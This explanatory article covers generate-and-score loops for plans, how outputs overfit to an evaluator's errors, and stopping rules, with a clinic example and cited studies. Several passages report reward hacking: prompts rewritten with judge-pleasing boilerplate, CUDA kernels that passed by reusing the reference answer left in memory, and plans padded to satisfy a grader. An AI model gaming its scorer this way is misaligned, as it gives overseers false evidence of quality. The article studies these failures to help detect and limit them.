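# Overfitting to the evaluator model when plans are generated and scored in a loop

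## How a loop that generates, scores and refines plans works

A generate-and-score loop produces a plan without a person reading every draft. A language model, the generator, writes a plan, and a scorer rates it. If the rating exceeds a set threshold, the loop stops and returns the plan. If not, the generator writes another, usually with the scorer's comments in its prompt. The scorer may be a second language model, a reward model (trained on human ratings), an ordinary program or a forecast. Researchers also call the scorer a verifier, judge or grader, and each draft a candidate.

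People build such loops because the real test takes too much time or too many resources to run on every plan. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) treats the scorer as a fast stand-in for a more demanding check that determines whether a candidate is correct. The paper tests its method on protein design, using the structure predictor ESMFold for the score and AlphaFold 3, which takes more compute, for the final check. For most plans, the final check is to carry out the plan and wait for the result, which is impractical for forty drafts. The loop therefore relies on the score, but every scorer overrates some plans, and a search for high scores finds those along with the good ones.

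In pseudocode:

```
feedback = none
repeat up to N times:
    plan = generator(task, earlier plans, feedback)
    score, feedback = scorer(task, plan)
    if score > benchmark: return plan
return the best plan so far, or none
```

In this invented example, patients at a clinic wait 50 minutes on average. The practice manager has a plan for shortening the wait and wants to know whether a model can write a better one. The scorer is a language model that reads a plan and estimates how many minutes it would cut. It estimates 10 minutes for the manager's plan, which becomes the benchmark.

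The generator produces a plan to add a second receptionist. The plan scores 6, with the comment that it ignores missed appointments. The next draft adds text-message reminders and scores 9, with the comment that nobody is responsible for following up. The generator then adds a weekly review meeting, a named lead and a table of targets. This draft scores 12, and the loop stops.

Suppose the clinic carries out this third draft and the wait falls by 7 minutes. The manager's plan would have cut it by 9. The reminders helped, but the meeting and the table of targets added three points to the score without shortening the wait.

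### Software that stops at a threshold

A few lines of code are enough to run this loop. In Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), a short published example, one model call writes a response and another returns a verdict and feedback. If the verdict isn't "PASS", the model tries again, given all the earlier attempts and the latest feedback. The code returns the first response that passes and sets no limit on the number of rounds.

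DSPy's *Output Refinement* documents two modules in DSPy, a library for building programs out of language-model calls. BestOfN attempts the same task repeatedly, and Refine adds feedback between attempts. Both stop once the reward reaches a threshold or the attempts run out. PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, stops by default as soon as the score meets a threshold, normally 8.0 out of 10. Users can switch to a mode that runs every iteration if they want to see the later scores too. OpenAI's *Self-Evolving Agents* applies the same stopping rule to refining an agent's instructions. It gives 0.8 as an example target score and ten retries as an example limit, after which engineers get an alert.

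By default, Strands Agents' *strands.vended_plugins.goal.plugin* sets no limit on the number of attempts and runs the judge on the same model as the agent it judges. If the scorer sometimes passes a bad plan, an uncapped loop that keeps producing new candidates will eventually return a plan, even if the generator cannot write a good one.

Anthropic's current products include several versions of this loop. *Define outcomes* describes a grader with its own context window (the text a model can take into account at once), which checks the work against a rubric and sends back an explanation. This repeats for up to three rounds by default and twenty at most. The sample rubric is for a discounted cash flow model, a spreadsheet that values a company by its projected earnings and is about the closest thing to a plan in these examples. Most of the rubric's lines check whether something is present,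 such as stated assumptions, a sensitivity analysis or separate operating expenses. A spreadsheet could satisfy nearly all of them and still forecast badly. According to *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the writing tool Spiral uses the feature so that users receive only drafts that meet the required standard.

The scorer may also see only part of the work. Anthropic explains that the evaluator model for the /goal command in Claude Code, its coding tool, reads the conversation after each turn but runs no commands and opens no files, so it can judge only what the working model has put in the conversation. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) recommends pairing such goals with a number that a program produces, such as a web page's Lighthouse score (an automated audit) reaching 90, with a limit of five tries.

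Documentation of this sort shows that stopping at a threshold is ordinary practice. It gives no evidence of how often a passing draft is good, and its examples are mostly code, prose and spreadsheets rather than plans for an organisation.

### Selection, refinement and training

A high score can come about in three ways, and they differ in how much the generator learns about the scorer.

In selection, the generator writes candidates separately and the loop keeps one, either the first to pass or the highest scorer in a batch of n (known as best-of-n). The clinic might ask for twenty plans from the same prompt. The generator doesn't use one plan's score to write another, so the scorer only affects which plan the loop keeps.

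In refinement, the generator uses the scorer's written feedback to write the next draft. That feedback can reveal the scoring rule. In DSPy's Refine module, for example, a language model writes hints for the next attempt based on the previous output and the reward function's code.

Training goes further and changes the generator's weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the model samples responses, a reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. If a clinic trained its generator this way, even the first drafts of plans for problems like this one would include review meetings. The textbook cites Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found that optimising hard enough against an imperfect reward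 model eventually lowers performance, as measured by a stronger reward model.

Training, selection and persistent text can all exploit the same scoring mistake. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) considers a scorer that rewards length without properly checking correctness. Training can make a model wordier, selection can keep the wordy candidates, and persistent text, such as a saved prompt, can acquire an instruction to elaborate. A misleading instruction in a shared prompt affects every later task that uses it, whereas a misleading revision during a single run spoils one answer. Wahi argues against any universal ranking of the methods by danger, because a small change can land on a nearby scoring error while a large one can miss every error.

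### The basic quantities

The true value of a plan, v, is how good it is by the standard its user cares about. For the third clinic draft, v is 7 minutes. Usually nobody can observe v when the loop stops, so Hegazy and colleagues model the correct verdict as a hidden label attached to each candidate. Researchers use a stand-in for v that they trust more than the scorer, such as human ratings or independently written tests, but these are imperfect too.

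The score, y, is the number the scorer gives, 12 in this case. Subtracting one from the other makes sense here only because both are in minutes. A rubric score of 8 out of 10 has no such common scale, so it is more useful to check whether higher-scoring plans tend to be better.

The 5-minute error can include both noise and bias. Suppose the clinic scores the same draft five times and gets 11, 13, 12, 10 and 14. The scatter is noise, which is error that changes each time the same plan is scored. The average is still 12, and its distance from 7 is bias, which is error that remains because the scorer consistently overrates some feature, here the outward signs of good management. Averaging repeated scores reduces noise but not bias.

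*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives examples of judge bias from months of running automatic prompt-improvement loops for contract analysis, compliance review and code assessment. One program in the code suite allocated memory in a busy loop and never released it, so it would crash under sustained load. The model judge scored it 4 out of 5 for robustness, with praise for its conventional naming, while the human expert scored it 1. Another program's error handling silently discarded every error, and the judge labeled it defensive. Wahi argues that this leniency is consistent, so a search can exploit it. This is one engineer's field report with small test suites, so it documents the failure without showing how common it is.

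For a pass-or-fail decision the useful quantities are shares. Let a "good" plan be one that would really beat the manager's, and let the generator write 100 candidates, of which 20 are good. The base rate, p, is 0.2. The scorer passes 18 of the 20 good plans, a true-pass rate t of 0.9, and 12 of the 80 bad ones, a false-pass rate f of 0.15. Thirty plans pass and 18 of them are good, so the precision is 60%. In general:

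precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) uses the same ratio in a study of mathematics, science questions and code. If a harder problem means that only 5 of the generator's 100 plans are good, while the scorer's two rates stay the same, precision drops to 24%. A scorer that looks dependable on one task can therefore return mostly bad plans on another, even if it is just as good at telling good plans from bad ones.

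If the candidates are independent and these rates stay constant, precision is also the chance that the first plan to pass is a good one, no matter how many failed before it. With refinement, the candidates are no longer independent, because each draft depends on the last.

### What overfitting means here

In statistics, a model overfits when it learns accidental features of its training examples and then does poorly on new ones. In a generate-and-score loop, the plans overfit to the scorer's errors, even if the scorer's weights never change. The score then rises more than the true value does, or rises while the true value falls. Between the clinic's second and third drafts, the score rose from 9 to 12 while the real saving stayed at 7 minutes.

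Researchers usually call overfitting to the evaluator "overoptimization" or "reward hacking". In the experiments in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), one model writes essays, an evaluator model scores them and gives feedback, and human annotators rate the same essays by the same criteria. The paper defines reward hacking as a significant divergence between the two sets of scores, whether or not the generator intends it.

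Wahi's field report describes a clear case of overfitting to the evaluator in compliance review. An optimizer rewrote an agent's prompt so that every explanation opened with boilerplate full of vocabulary the judge scored highly. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent identified defects no more precisely than before.

Selection alone can cause overfitting to the scorer, even when the generator and scorer are both frozen. Wahi's framework paper gives an artificial example with five possible outputs. One is nearly worthless (true value 0.10) but gets the top score of 1.00, and the generator produces it only once in 200 tries. The best output has a true value of 0.90 and a score of 0.80. A single draw has an average true value of 0.31. If the loop keeps only the top-scoring output from each batch, the average true value rises to about 0.68 as batches get larger,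 then falls towards 0.10, because a batch of a thousand draws contains the nearly worthless output more than 99% of the time. These are exact calculations on made-up numbers, so they prove only that such overfitting is possible.

Selection can exploit an error in this way only if the error favours some plans over others. If the scorer added exactly 3 minutes to every plan, the best-scoring plan would still be the best plan. The loop could still go wrong if plans had to meet a fixed target of 10 minutes, because a plan worth 8 would score 11 and pass. If plans were instead compared with the manager's plan, scored by the same model, both scores would include the extra 3 minutes and the error would cancel.

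The scorer may also have overfitted in the ordinary statistical sense before the loop starts. Wahi tuned the prompt for a code-quality judge on 15 directories until its scores exactly matched the reference scores 80% of the time. With the same prompt, the exact-match rate across the full set of 54 directories was 51.9%. A model had supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54, so the second figure mostly measures agreement with another model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that reward models run the same risk because they too learn from finite data.

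The two problems compound. Suppose the clinic's scorer was trained on thirty past plans, and the three with home visits happened to do well, so it now overrates home visits. This matters little in an ordinary batch, where hardly any plans mention them, but a great deal once a search for high scores puts them in every draft. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) derives this link mathematically for reward models, showing that with limited data, the standard way of fitting the reward can leave the policy that maximises it far from the best one. More training examples would help correct the bias towards home visits, but not a rubric that omits staff costs. The loop can still fit plans to that omission, even though the scorer has not overfitted to any data.

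### Three questions for the user

A plan that beats the benchmark may still be bad. The clinic's scorer had a precision of 60% on one task and 24% on another, so a pass means little unless the user has some idea of the base rate. Picking the plan with the highest of many noisy scores adds a further overestimate, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse.

*Does refinement enlarge the scorer's bias?* The clinic's generator added reminders in response to one comment and a meeting in response to another. Both comments seemed reasonable and both changes raised the score, but only the reminders shortened the wait. Telling the useful change from the useless one requires comparing the scores with some outside judgment after each round, as the essay experiments do with human ratings.

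A test of the scorer has to include this generator's own plans, because a test on bad plans from another source may be too easy. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models the false-pass rate as a property of the particular errors a generator makes, and the dangerous errors are those the generator tends to make and the scorer misses. Adding more scorers may not help much, since Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on a mathematics benchmark were accepted by at least six of eight model judges. The verdicts in the test therefore have to come from a held-out judge, meaning a person, model or test whose verdicts never feed back into the loop. For the clinic, that could be an experienced receptionist who reads the drafts without seeing their scores, or a month's trial of the winning plan.

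## Choosing a scorer for the kind of plan

The clinic's scorer gave only an overall opinion, but some parts of a plan allow firmer checks. A short program can check that the new rota gives every receptionist a lunch break and that the extra hours fit the budget. A simulation of a morning's appointments can estimate how a second receptionist would affect the queue. A reader is needed to check whether the plan names someone to follow up missed appointments, but that is a specific question. Only the remaining questions, such as whether the staff would go along with the plan, need a general judgment.

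| Scorer | What it checks well | Errors that remain | What could reveal them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program applying exact rules | Dates, budgets, capacities, order of steps | Missing or wrong rules, bugs | Passing plans that an expert rejects; a second checker written separately |
| Simulator | How the steps work in combination | False assumptions | Past cases with known results; reruns with other assumptions |
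| Model applying a rubric | Whether the plan covers named requirements | Lenient grading, rewards for padding, requirements nobody listed | Blind ratings by experts; a different model as grader |
| Model giving an overall opinion | Qualities that nobody has managed to write down | Bias towards length, confident wording and familiar formats | Expert rankings; real outcomes |

The scorers lower in the table can cover more of what the user cares about, but their mistakes are harder to find.

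### Exact rules

In the AI field of automated planning, a plan is a list of actions. The planning problem specifies the starting state, the goal, and the conditions each action needs and the changes it makes, usually in a notation called PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) defines a valid plan as one in which every action is possible in the state where it occurs and the final state satisfies the goal. A program can check both requirements, and the standard one is VAL. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) explains that VAL also identifies the first action whose conditions aren't met. In Blocksworld, a test domain in which a hand moves blocks one at a time, VAL rejects any plan that picks up a block with another on top of it.

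Researchers call such a checker "sound". If the PDDL description is right and the code has no bugs, the false-pass rate is zero, so every plan that passes is valid, even if the generator rarely writes a valid one. A longer search then takes more time but doesn't make the result less trustworthy. Other programs can prove that a problem has no valid plan, which failed drafts can't prove no matter how many there are.

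Few people write their plans in PDDL, but programs can also check plans written in ordinary language. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) uses such checks. One of its problems asks for sixteen days in five European cities, using only direct flights, with a show in Madrid on days 3 to 7 and a wedding in Santorini between days 7 and 12. A program scores each proposed itinerary by the constraints it breaks and returns a description of the faults.

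Their search method, Mind Evolution, borrows from genetic algorithms. The generator writes five itineraries and revises each three times. For each revision, the model first acts as a critic and interprets the program's feedback, then acts as an author and rewrites the plan. To start the next generation, the system randomly picks up to five earlier plans, favoring higher scores, and asks the model to combine and improve them. Four such populations develop in parallel. The system copies good plans from one population to the next, and every three generations it replaces the two weakest populations with copies of strong plans. The search stops at the first plan that satisfies every constraint, or after ten generations and at most 800 candidates. For meeting schedules, the search runs to its limit because some meetings may be impossible to fit in and nobody knows the best achievable score in advance.

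With Gemini 1.5 Flash as the generator, single attempts solved 5.6% of the validation problems in TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trips with budgets and preferences. Sampling up to 800 independent plans solved 55.6%, and Mind Evolution solved 95.6%. The three figures were 20.6%, 77.2% and 96.2% on multi-city trips like the one above, and 20.8%, 69.4% and 85.0% on meeting schedules. Passing the unsolved problems to the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro raised Mind Evolution's success rates on the three tasks to 100%, 100% and 98.4%. Results on separate test problems were almost as high.

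Removing only the program's written feedback lowered success on TravelPlanner from 91.1% to 76.1%. Some of the benchmark's rules, such as returning to the starting city and never visiting a restaurant twice, do not appear in the problem, so the generator can learn them only from feedback. Learning to satisfy the scorer produced valid trips here, rather than a useless weekly meeting as at the clinic, because the scorer's rules were the definition of a valid trip. Success on these benchmarks means satisfying their constraints, so a rate of 95.6% does not show whether anyone would enjoy the trips. Lee and colleagues left learned scorers to future work because such scorers can be noisy and unreliable.

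### Scoring valid plans by length

A valid plan can still be a poor one, and the usual measure of quality in automated planning is the number of actions. *GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) searched for short plans by having GPT-4o write Python programs, each meant to solve a whole family of problems, such as ferrying cars between islands. A validator checked every plan the programs produced. A program's score was the average length of its plans on five to ten training problems, with a large penalty for any problem it failed. Programs with good scores then went back into the prompt as examples to improve on.

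The researchers tested the final programs on thirty new problems in each of eight domains. On a scale where 1 means matching the shortest plan that any method found, the programs averaged 0.91, and Fast Downward, a conventional planner with a thirty-minute limit, averaged 0.93. When the researchers gave every program the same score, the average fell to about 0.56, so the search depended on the information in the score. The program for another domain, the puzzle game Sokoban, solved none of its problems. In Sokoban, one wrong push can make the goal unreachable.

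Testing on new problems guards against programs that work well only on the ten problems they were tuned on, but it cannot reveal what plan length omits. Plan length counts every action as 1, so a sea crossing scores the same as driving a car onto the ferry, and one risky step scores better than two safe ones. Actions in these problems also always succeed, so the ferry never breaks down. A clinic that scored plans by length would favour "replace the booking system", a single step, over three small changes to the reminders. PDDL allows a separate cost for each action, which would help if the costs were known. Murray and colleagues list measures beyond length as future work.

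One advantage of scoring plans by length is that a conventional planner can sometimes compute the shortest possible plan. Gieselmann, von Huelsen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement for Fast, High-Quality Plan Generation*, repeatedly trained a model on improved versions of its own plans. The resulting plans were on average 30% shorter than those of the planner that supplied the original data, and more than 80% were optimal where the optimum was known. Comparing plans with a known optimum shows how much they could still improve. It can also expose a faulty scorer, since a "valid" plan shorter than the proven minimum means the validity check is wrong.

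### Gaps in scoring code and simulators

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, ran into such a fault in February 2025. It announced a system in which language models wrote and evolved CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips, and claimed that many of the results were several times faster than the standard versions. The scorer was ordinary code that ran each kernel, compared its output with a reference program's, and measured the time.

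Outside programmers soon noticed that some of the speedups were implausible. The scoring code did not check that a kernel did the computation itself. The reference program's correct answer could remain in memory, so a kernel could return that answer with almost no work, pass the comparison and record a very fast time. Sakana acknowledged the fault, tightened the scoring code and began revising its results, and the largest speedups disappeared.

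This case concerns code rather than plans, and no model misjudged anything. The comparison was exact, but a matching output did not prove that the kernel had computed it. A checker for travel plans could have the same kind of gap if it adds up the prices in an itinerary and compares the total with the budget. An over-budget itinerary can then pass by leaving out the hotel bill.

A simulator's assumptions are a further source of error. If the clinic's waiting-room simulation assumes that every patient arrives on time, the search will favour plans that pack appointments back to back. These plans score highly in the simulation but fail on a morning when three patients are late. Before starting the loop, the manager could run last month's timetable through the simulator and compare the predicted waits with the recorded ones. Rerunning the winning plan with late arrivals would show whether its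 score depends on punctuality.

### Models that check plans against rules

Giving a model the rules and asking it whether a plan is valid takes less work than writing a checker. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, tested this approach on 100 Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 wrote a plan, then judged it under a separate prompt and explained any faults. The explanation went back to the generator, and the loop ended when the judge approved a plan or after fifteen rounds. For comparison, the researchers ran a second loop with VAL as the scorer, and they used VAL to grade the final plans from both loops.

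GPT-4 solved 40% of the problems in a single attempt, 55% in the loop with GPT-4 as judge, and 88% in the loop with VAL. The researchers note that some of the gain from 40% to 55% may come from having more than one attempt.

GPT-4 approved 92 of the 100 final plans, and 38 of those were invalid, a precision of 59%. It passed 38 of the 45 invalid final plans, or 84%. That figure overstates how often GPT-4 passes an invalid plan on first reading, because the loop discards the bad plans it catches and continues until it passes one. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) found that GPT-4 passed 64 of the 345 invalid plans in a set of 500 Blocksworld plans, about 19%. This rate is approximate because the paper's overall accuracy figure for Blocksworld implies more errors than its counts do. If the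 attempts were independent, a checker with that rate would pass at least one of fifteen invalid plans about 95% of the time.

Stechly and colleagues also ran the loop on other tasks, with 100 problems each. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules as Blocksworld but uses misleading names. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

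| Task | Single attempt | GPT-4 as checker | Sound checker, reports first error | Sound checker, 25 attempts, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 14 |

On three of the tasks, the loop with GPT-4 as checker did worse than a single attempt. In two of these cases, the main reason was that GPT-4 rejected correct answers. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 valid Mystery Blocksworld plans, so the loop replaced good answers with later, worse ones. Asking the same question 25 times and letting a sound checker pick the answer beat GPT-4's detailed criticism on every task.

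These results are out of date on how well models generate plans. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro outperforms the best conventional planners on standard competition tasks, that GPT-5 is competitive with them, and that such models can write valid plans several hundred steps long. A better generator raises the base rate of valid plans, and with it the scorer's precision. But the study verified every plan with VAL, so it doesn't measure how well these models check plans.

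*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) came closer to repeating the experiment, though with models from October 2024. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 49.8% in one attempt and 85.5% when it criticised its own plans. Taking a majority vote over five separate checks raised this to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% the same loop reached with VAL. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5% with self-criticism but no voting.

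Much of the difference from 2023 comes from the instructions to the checker. Bohnet and colleagues gave the model the formal definition of every action and told it to go through the plan in order, checking each action's conditions and writing out the resulting state. They then removed these instructions piece by piece in tests on harder problems with up to seven blocks. Accuracy rose from 55.7% on the first attempt to 79.5% after ten rounds of criticism with the full instructions, but only from 56.1% to 57.5% when the model was just asked to reason through the plan and verify it. False passes were still the most frequent error, and false rejections were very rare.

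A model can also translate the plan into a formal description for a program to judge. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) tested this with a model checker, a program that determines whether a described system satisfies a stated property. GPT-5's translations led to the right verdict on 95.89% of plans, and GPT-4o's on about 52%. Some of GPT-5's translations passed the formal check without fully reflecting the plan's intended meaning. Because the program can correctly check a wrong translation, a person reviewing such a system should compare some translations with the original plans.

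### Rubrics for open-ended plans

Research plans have no goal state for a program to test, and carrying them out is slow. In medicine, faithful simulators aren't feasible either. Goel, Hazra and colleagues therefore used rubrics taken from published papers to train a model to write research plans (*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, 2025). Their scorer is used in training rather than in a search at the time of use, but it also has to rate plans that nobody has carried out.

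To build the rubrics, Llama 4 Maverick read each paper and picked out up to three insights the research depended on. For each insight, it described the problem as the researchers would have faced it beforehand, listed fifteen requirements for a good plan, and summarised a reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4 then cut the requirements to ten and kept the best example from each paper. The generator receives the task but not the rubric. One example asks for a way to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Half of its rubric repeats demands stated in the task, such as full automation, and the other half covers things a good researcher would think of unprompted, such as stopping the revisions before they overfit.

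The grader was a frozen copy of the generator, Qwen3-30B, from before training. It had the same weaknesses as the untrained generator, but access to the rubric and the reference solution made grading easier than planning. For each of the ten requirements, the grader listed any general faults in the relevant part of the plan, such as vagueness, an overlooked flaw or wasted effort. A requirement counted as satisfied only if this list was empty, and the score was the share of requirements satisfied. Models of this size tended to grade too leniently, so the researchers also had the grader write down the plan's weaknesses before grading.

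In early runs the plans became much longer. A longer plan is more likely to touch on each requirement, and model graders also tend to favour length. The researchers therefore limited the final plan to 750 words and subtracted a full point, the most a plan could earn, for exceeding the limit. This stopped plans from scoring higher just by being longer, but they could still fill the 750 words with details chosen to satisfy the grader.

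Later in training, the planner seems to have overfit to Qwen, at least by the standard of Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model that also graded the plans but didn't contribute to the training reward. Both models' scores improved until about step 120. After that, Qwen's scores kept rising but Claude's did not, and the plans contained more unnecessary detail. On cost and effort, Qwen's ratings improved while Claude's got worse. The researchers went back to the version from step 100.

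They then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from that version with plans from the untrained model. Three experts judged each of 100 research goals and had 45 minutes per comparison, or 225 hours in total. According to the paper's abstract, the experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of goals, but according to its results section, the 70% is a share of individual judgments. The untrained model's plans had an average rating of 7.31 out of 10, and the trained model's plans 7.89. Experts preferred the trained model's plans in 77% of comparisons on meeting the requirements and 73% on the likely quality of the outcome, but only 44% on clarity and 36% on feasibility.

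The low feasibility figure suggests that the grader's neglect of cost and effort had already affected the plans at step 100, before the overall scores diverged. The rubrics seem a less likely cause, since the experts considered 84% of the items necessary for a good plan. Claude was not a fully held-out judge, because it had filtered the rubrics and its scores helped decide which version to keep. The experts were fully held out, but they never rated a plan from the later steps, and nobody carried out any of the plans. For medicine and other sciences, the only evidence comes from a panel of three models. On the machine-learning plans, that panel's agreement with the experts was 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

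### Where an overall opinion still has a place

A general verdict is the easiest score to ask for, but the experiments suggest it should be the last choice. In Blocksworld, Gemini's criticism was nearly useless until the prompt broke the verdict into separate checks. Goel and colleagues found that listing specific faults gave better-grounded scores than asking directly for a number. They also trained a smaller model using a grader that had only the general guidelines, without the requirements specific to each goal. Claude judged that the model's plans satisfied 20.9% of the rubric items, compared with 29.7% when the training grader had both. With only the specific requirements, the figure was 19.8%, so a checklist of topics is not enough on its own either.

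For real-world plans, Stechly and colleagues propose using several partial critics, each checking what it can, and accepting a plan only when all of them agree. Their experiments did not test this arrangement, and it works less well if the critics make the same mistakes. The clinic could still use it to check for different kinds of failure separately. A program would reject any plan that breaks the rota or the budget. A model would then answer specific questions, such as who phones patients who missed an appointment. The clinic would use the model's overall opinion only to rank the remaining plans, so a polished management structure could not make up for hiring a receptionist the clinic can't afford.

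## Stopping at the first plan that beats the benchmark

Suppose the clinic requests plans one at a time from the same prompt and stops at the first one that passes or after N tries. How far the manager can trust the result depends on the scorer, how often the generator writes a good plan and, in some cases, how long the search took. The arithmetic is simplest when the scorer only passes or fails a plan, so that case comes before numerical scores.

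### What the stopping rule guarantees

Let p again be the share of the generator's plans that are good, and t and f the shares of good and bad plans that the scorer passes. Any one try then ends the loop with probability

s = pt + (1 − p)f

For the loop to end with a good plan on try k, the first k − 1 plans must all fail, which has probability (1 − s)^(k − 1), and plan k must be good and pass, which has probability pt. Adding these chances over N tries gives

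chance of ending with a good plan = (pt/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The part in brackets is the chance that any plan passes within N tries, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction pt/s is the precision, which doesn't depend on N. More tries make the loop more likely to return something, but they can't raise the chance that it returns a good plan above pt/s.

Iyengar proves this formula for a loop that draws all N candidates and then picks at random among those that pass. Picking at random is equivalent to shuffling the candidates and taking the first that passes, so the formula also covers early stopping. In simulations based on programming-contest problems, stopping at the first pass did about as well as drawing every sample and used 5% to 25% less of the budget.

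The table shows, as percentages, how a loop ends on two tasks when the scorer has t = 0.9 and f = 0.05. Precision is 67% on the task with p = 0.10 and 15% on the task with p = 0.01.

| Tries allowed | p = 0.10: good plan | bad plan | no plan | p = 0.01: good plan | bad plan | no plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34 | 17 | 48 | 4 | 22 | 74 |
| 10 | 51 | 26 | 23 | 7 | 38 | 55 |
| 20 | 63 | 32 | 5 | 11 | 59 | 30 |
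| 50 | 67 | 33 | 0 | 15 | 80 | 5 |

On the harder task, increasing the number of tries from 5 to 50 raises the chance of a good plan by 11 percentage points and the chance of a bad one by 58.

A pass multiplies the odds that a plan is good by t/f, which is 18 here. Raising t to 1 would increase precision on the harder task only from 15% to 17%. Reaching 67% would require reducing f from 5% to below 0.5%. A loop that can keep trying should therefore use a strict scorer, even if it rejects many good plans.

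Published error rates show how large the difference can be. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the automatic checkers used to train language models. On a set of mathematics problems, one model judge passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A reward model in another study passed 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. At a base rate of 10%, a loop with the judge's error rates would stop after fewer than three tries on average, with a precision of 22%. With the reward model's rates, it would stop after about thirteen tries, with a precision of 77%. The second study used artificially corrupted wrong answers, so the figures can't be used to rank the two scorers, but they show why a low f matters more than a high t in a loop.

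All of this assumes the candidates are independent. A generator that keeps writing nearly the same plan gets fewer real tries than the counter shows, and Iyengar's formula doesn't model these near-duplicates.

### When a late pass deserves less trust

When the manager knows a task's base rate, a pass on try 40 deserves as much trust as a pass on try 1. Usually, though, she doesn't know it. Suppose her task is equally likely to be either of the two in the table. A plan that passes on the first try is then good 51% of the time. After sixteen failures, the chance that she has the harder task has risen from 50% to 80%, and a plan that passes on try 17 is good only 35% of the time. For a pass on try 40, the figure is 19%, and it keeps falling towards 15% with further tries.

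This argument works because the two tasks differ in base rate. If the scorer is instead more lenient on one task than on the other, the effect can reverse. Suppose p is 0.10 on both tasks, but f is 0.05 on one and 0.5 on the other. A pass on the first try is then good 27% of the time and a pass on the fifth try 55%, because a search with a lenient scorer seldom lasts that long. Both effects can be present at once. Iyengar found that a model judging software patches was more lenient on the easier issues.

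At least in mathematics, late passes are more often wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) grouped problems by how many attempts it took to get both a pass and a failure from an automatic checker. Human experts and two language models then rechecked a random sample of the answers that had passed. The table gives the percentage of these answers that the experts and each model judged to be wrong.

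| Attempts needed | Human experts | Qwen2.5-72B-IT | DS-R1-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.0 | 6.7 | 11.8 |
| 3–4 | 35.0 | 9.5 | 18.4 |
| 5–8 | 49.0 | 12.6 | 24.4 |

The share of wrong answers rises with the number of attempts in every column. But the larger Qwen model found about a quarter as many errors as the experts, and the other model found about half as many. A user who relied on the larger Qwen model would have estimated the precision of the latest passes at 87% instead of 51%.

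Rao and colleagues also derive the increase mathematically. They assume that the checker never rejects a right answer and that a problem that needs N attempts has a pass rate of exactly 1/N. The share of passed answers that are wrong is then (N − 1)f/(1 − f). With f = 0.05, that is 5% at two attempts and 37% at eight. The second assumption overstates the risk that a late pass is wrong, because bad luck can also delay a pass on an easy problem.

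### How many tries are worth the risk

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already found the same pattern in code. They had language models write programs for two standard benchmarks, kept the programs that passed the original tests, and ran those on much larger test sets. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A program for this task wrongly converted every number to an integer but still passed the original tests, because they contained only integers. It failed the larger set, which included decimals.

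The share of returned programs that were wrong grew as the researchers allowed more attempts. Most tasks were either very easy or very hard for a given model. The easy ones passed within a few attempts, so later passes came mainly from hard tasks, where the model was more likely to write a wrong program that passed the tests than a correct one. The increase was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and gradual for the Code Llama models, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

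They then gave each correct program a reward of 1 and each wrong one a penalty, ignoring computing time. With a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted.

The same reasoning limits how many tries the clinic should allow. If a bad plan does c times as much harm as a good plan does good, returning a plan is worthwhile only if its chance of being good is above c/(1 + c). With c = 1, the plan must be good more than half the time. For the equal mix of tasks above, that chance drops below 50% on the third try, so the loop should stop after two. With c = 0.5, the break-even point is 33%, and the loop can run for 18 tries. On a task with a known base rate, there is no such limit. With a precision of 67%, the loop should run until a plan passes if c is 1, and should not start if c is 4.

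### A stronger generator needs a new threshold

Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Stroebl and colleagues calculated that several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. Changing the generator also changes the scorer's false-pass rate, so a stronger generator may not be the simple remedy these results suggest.

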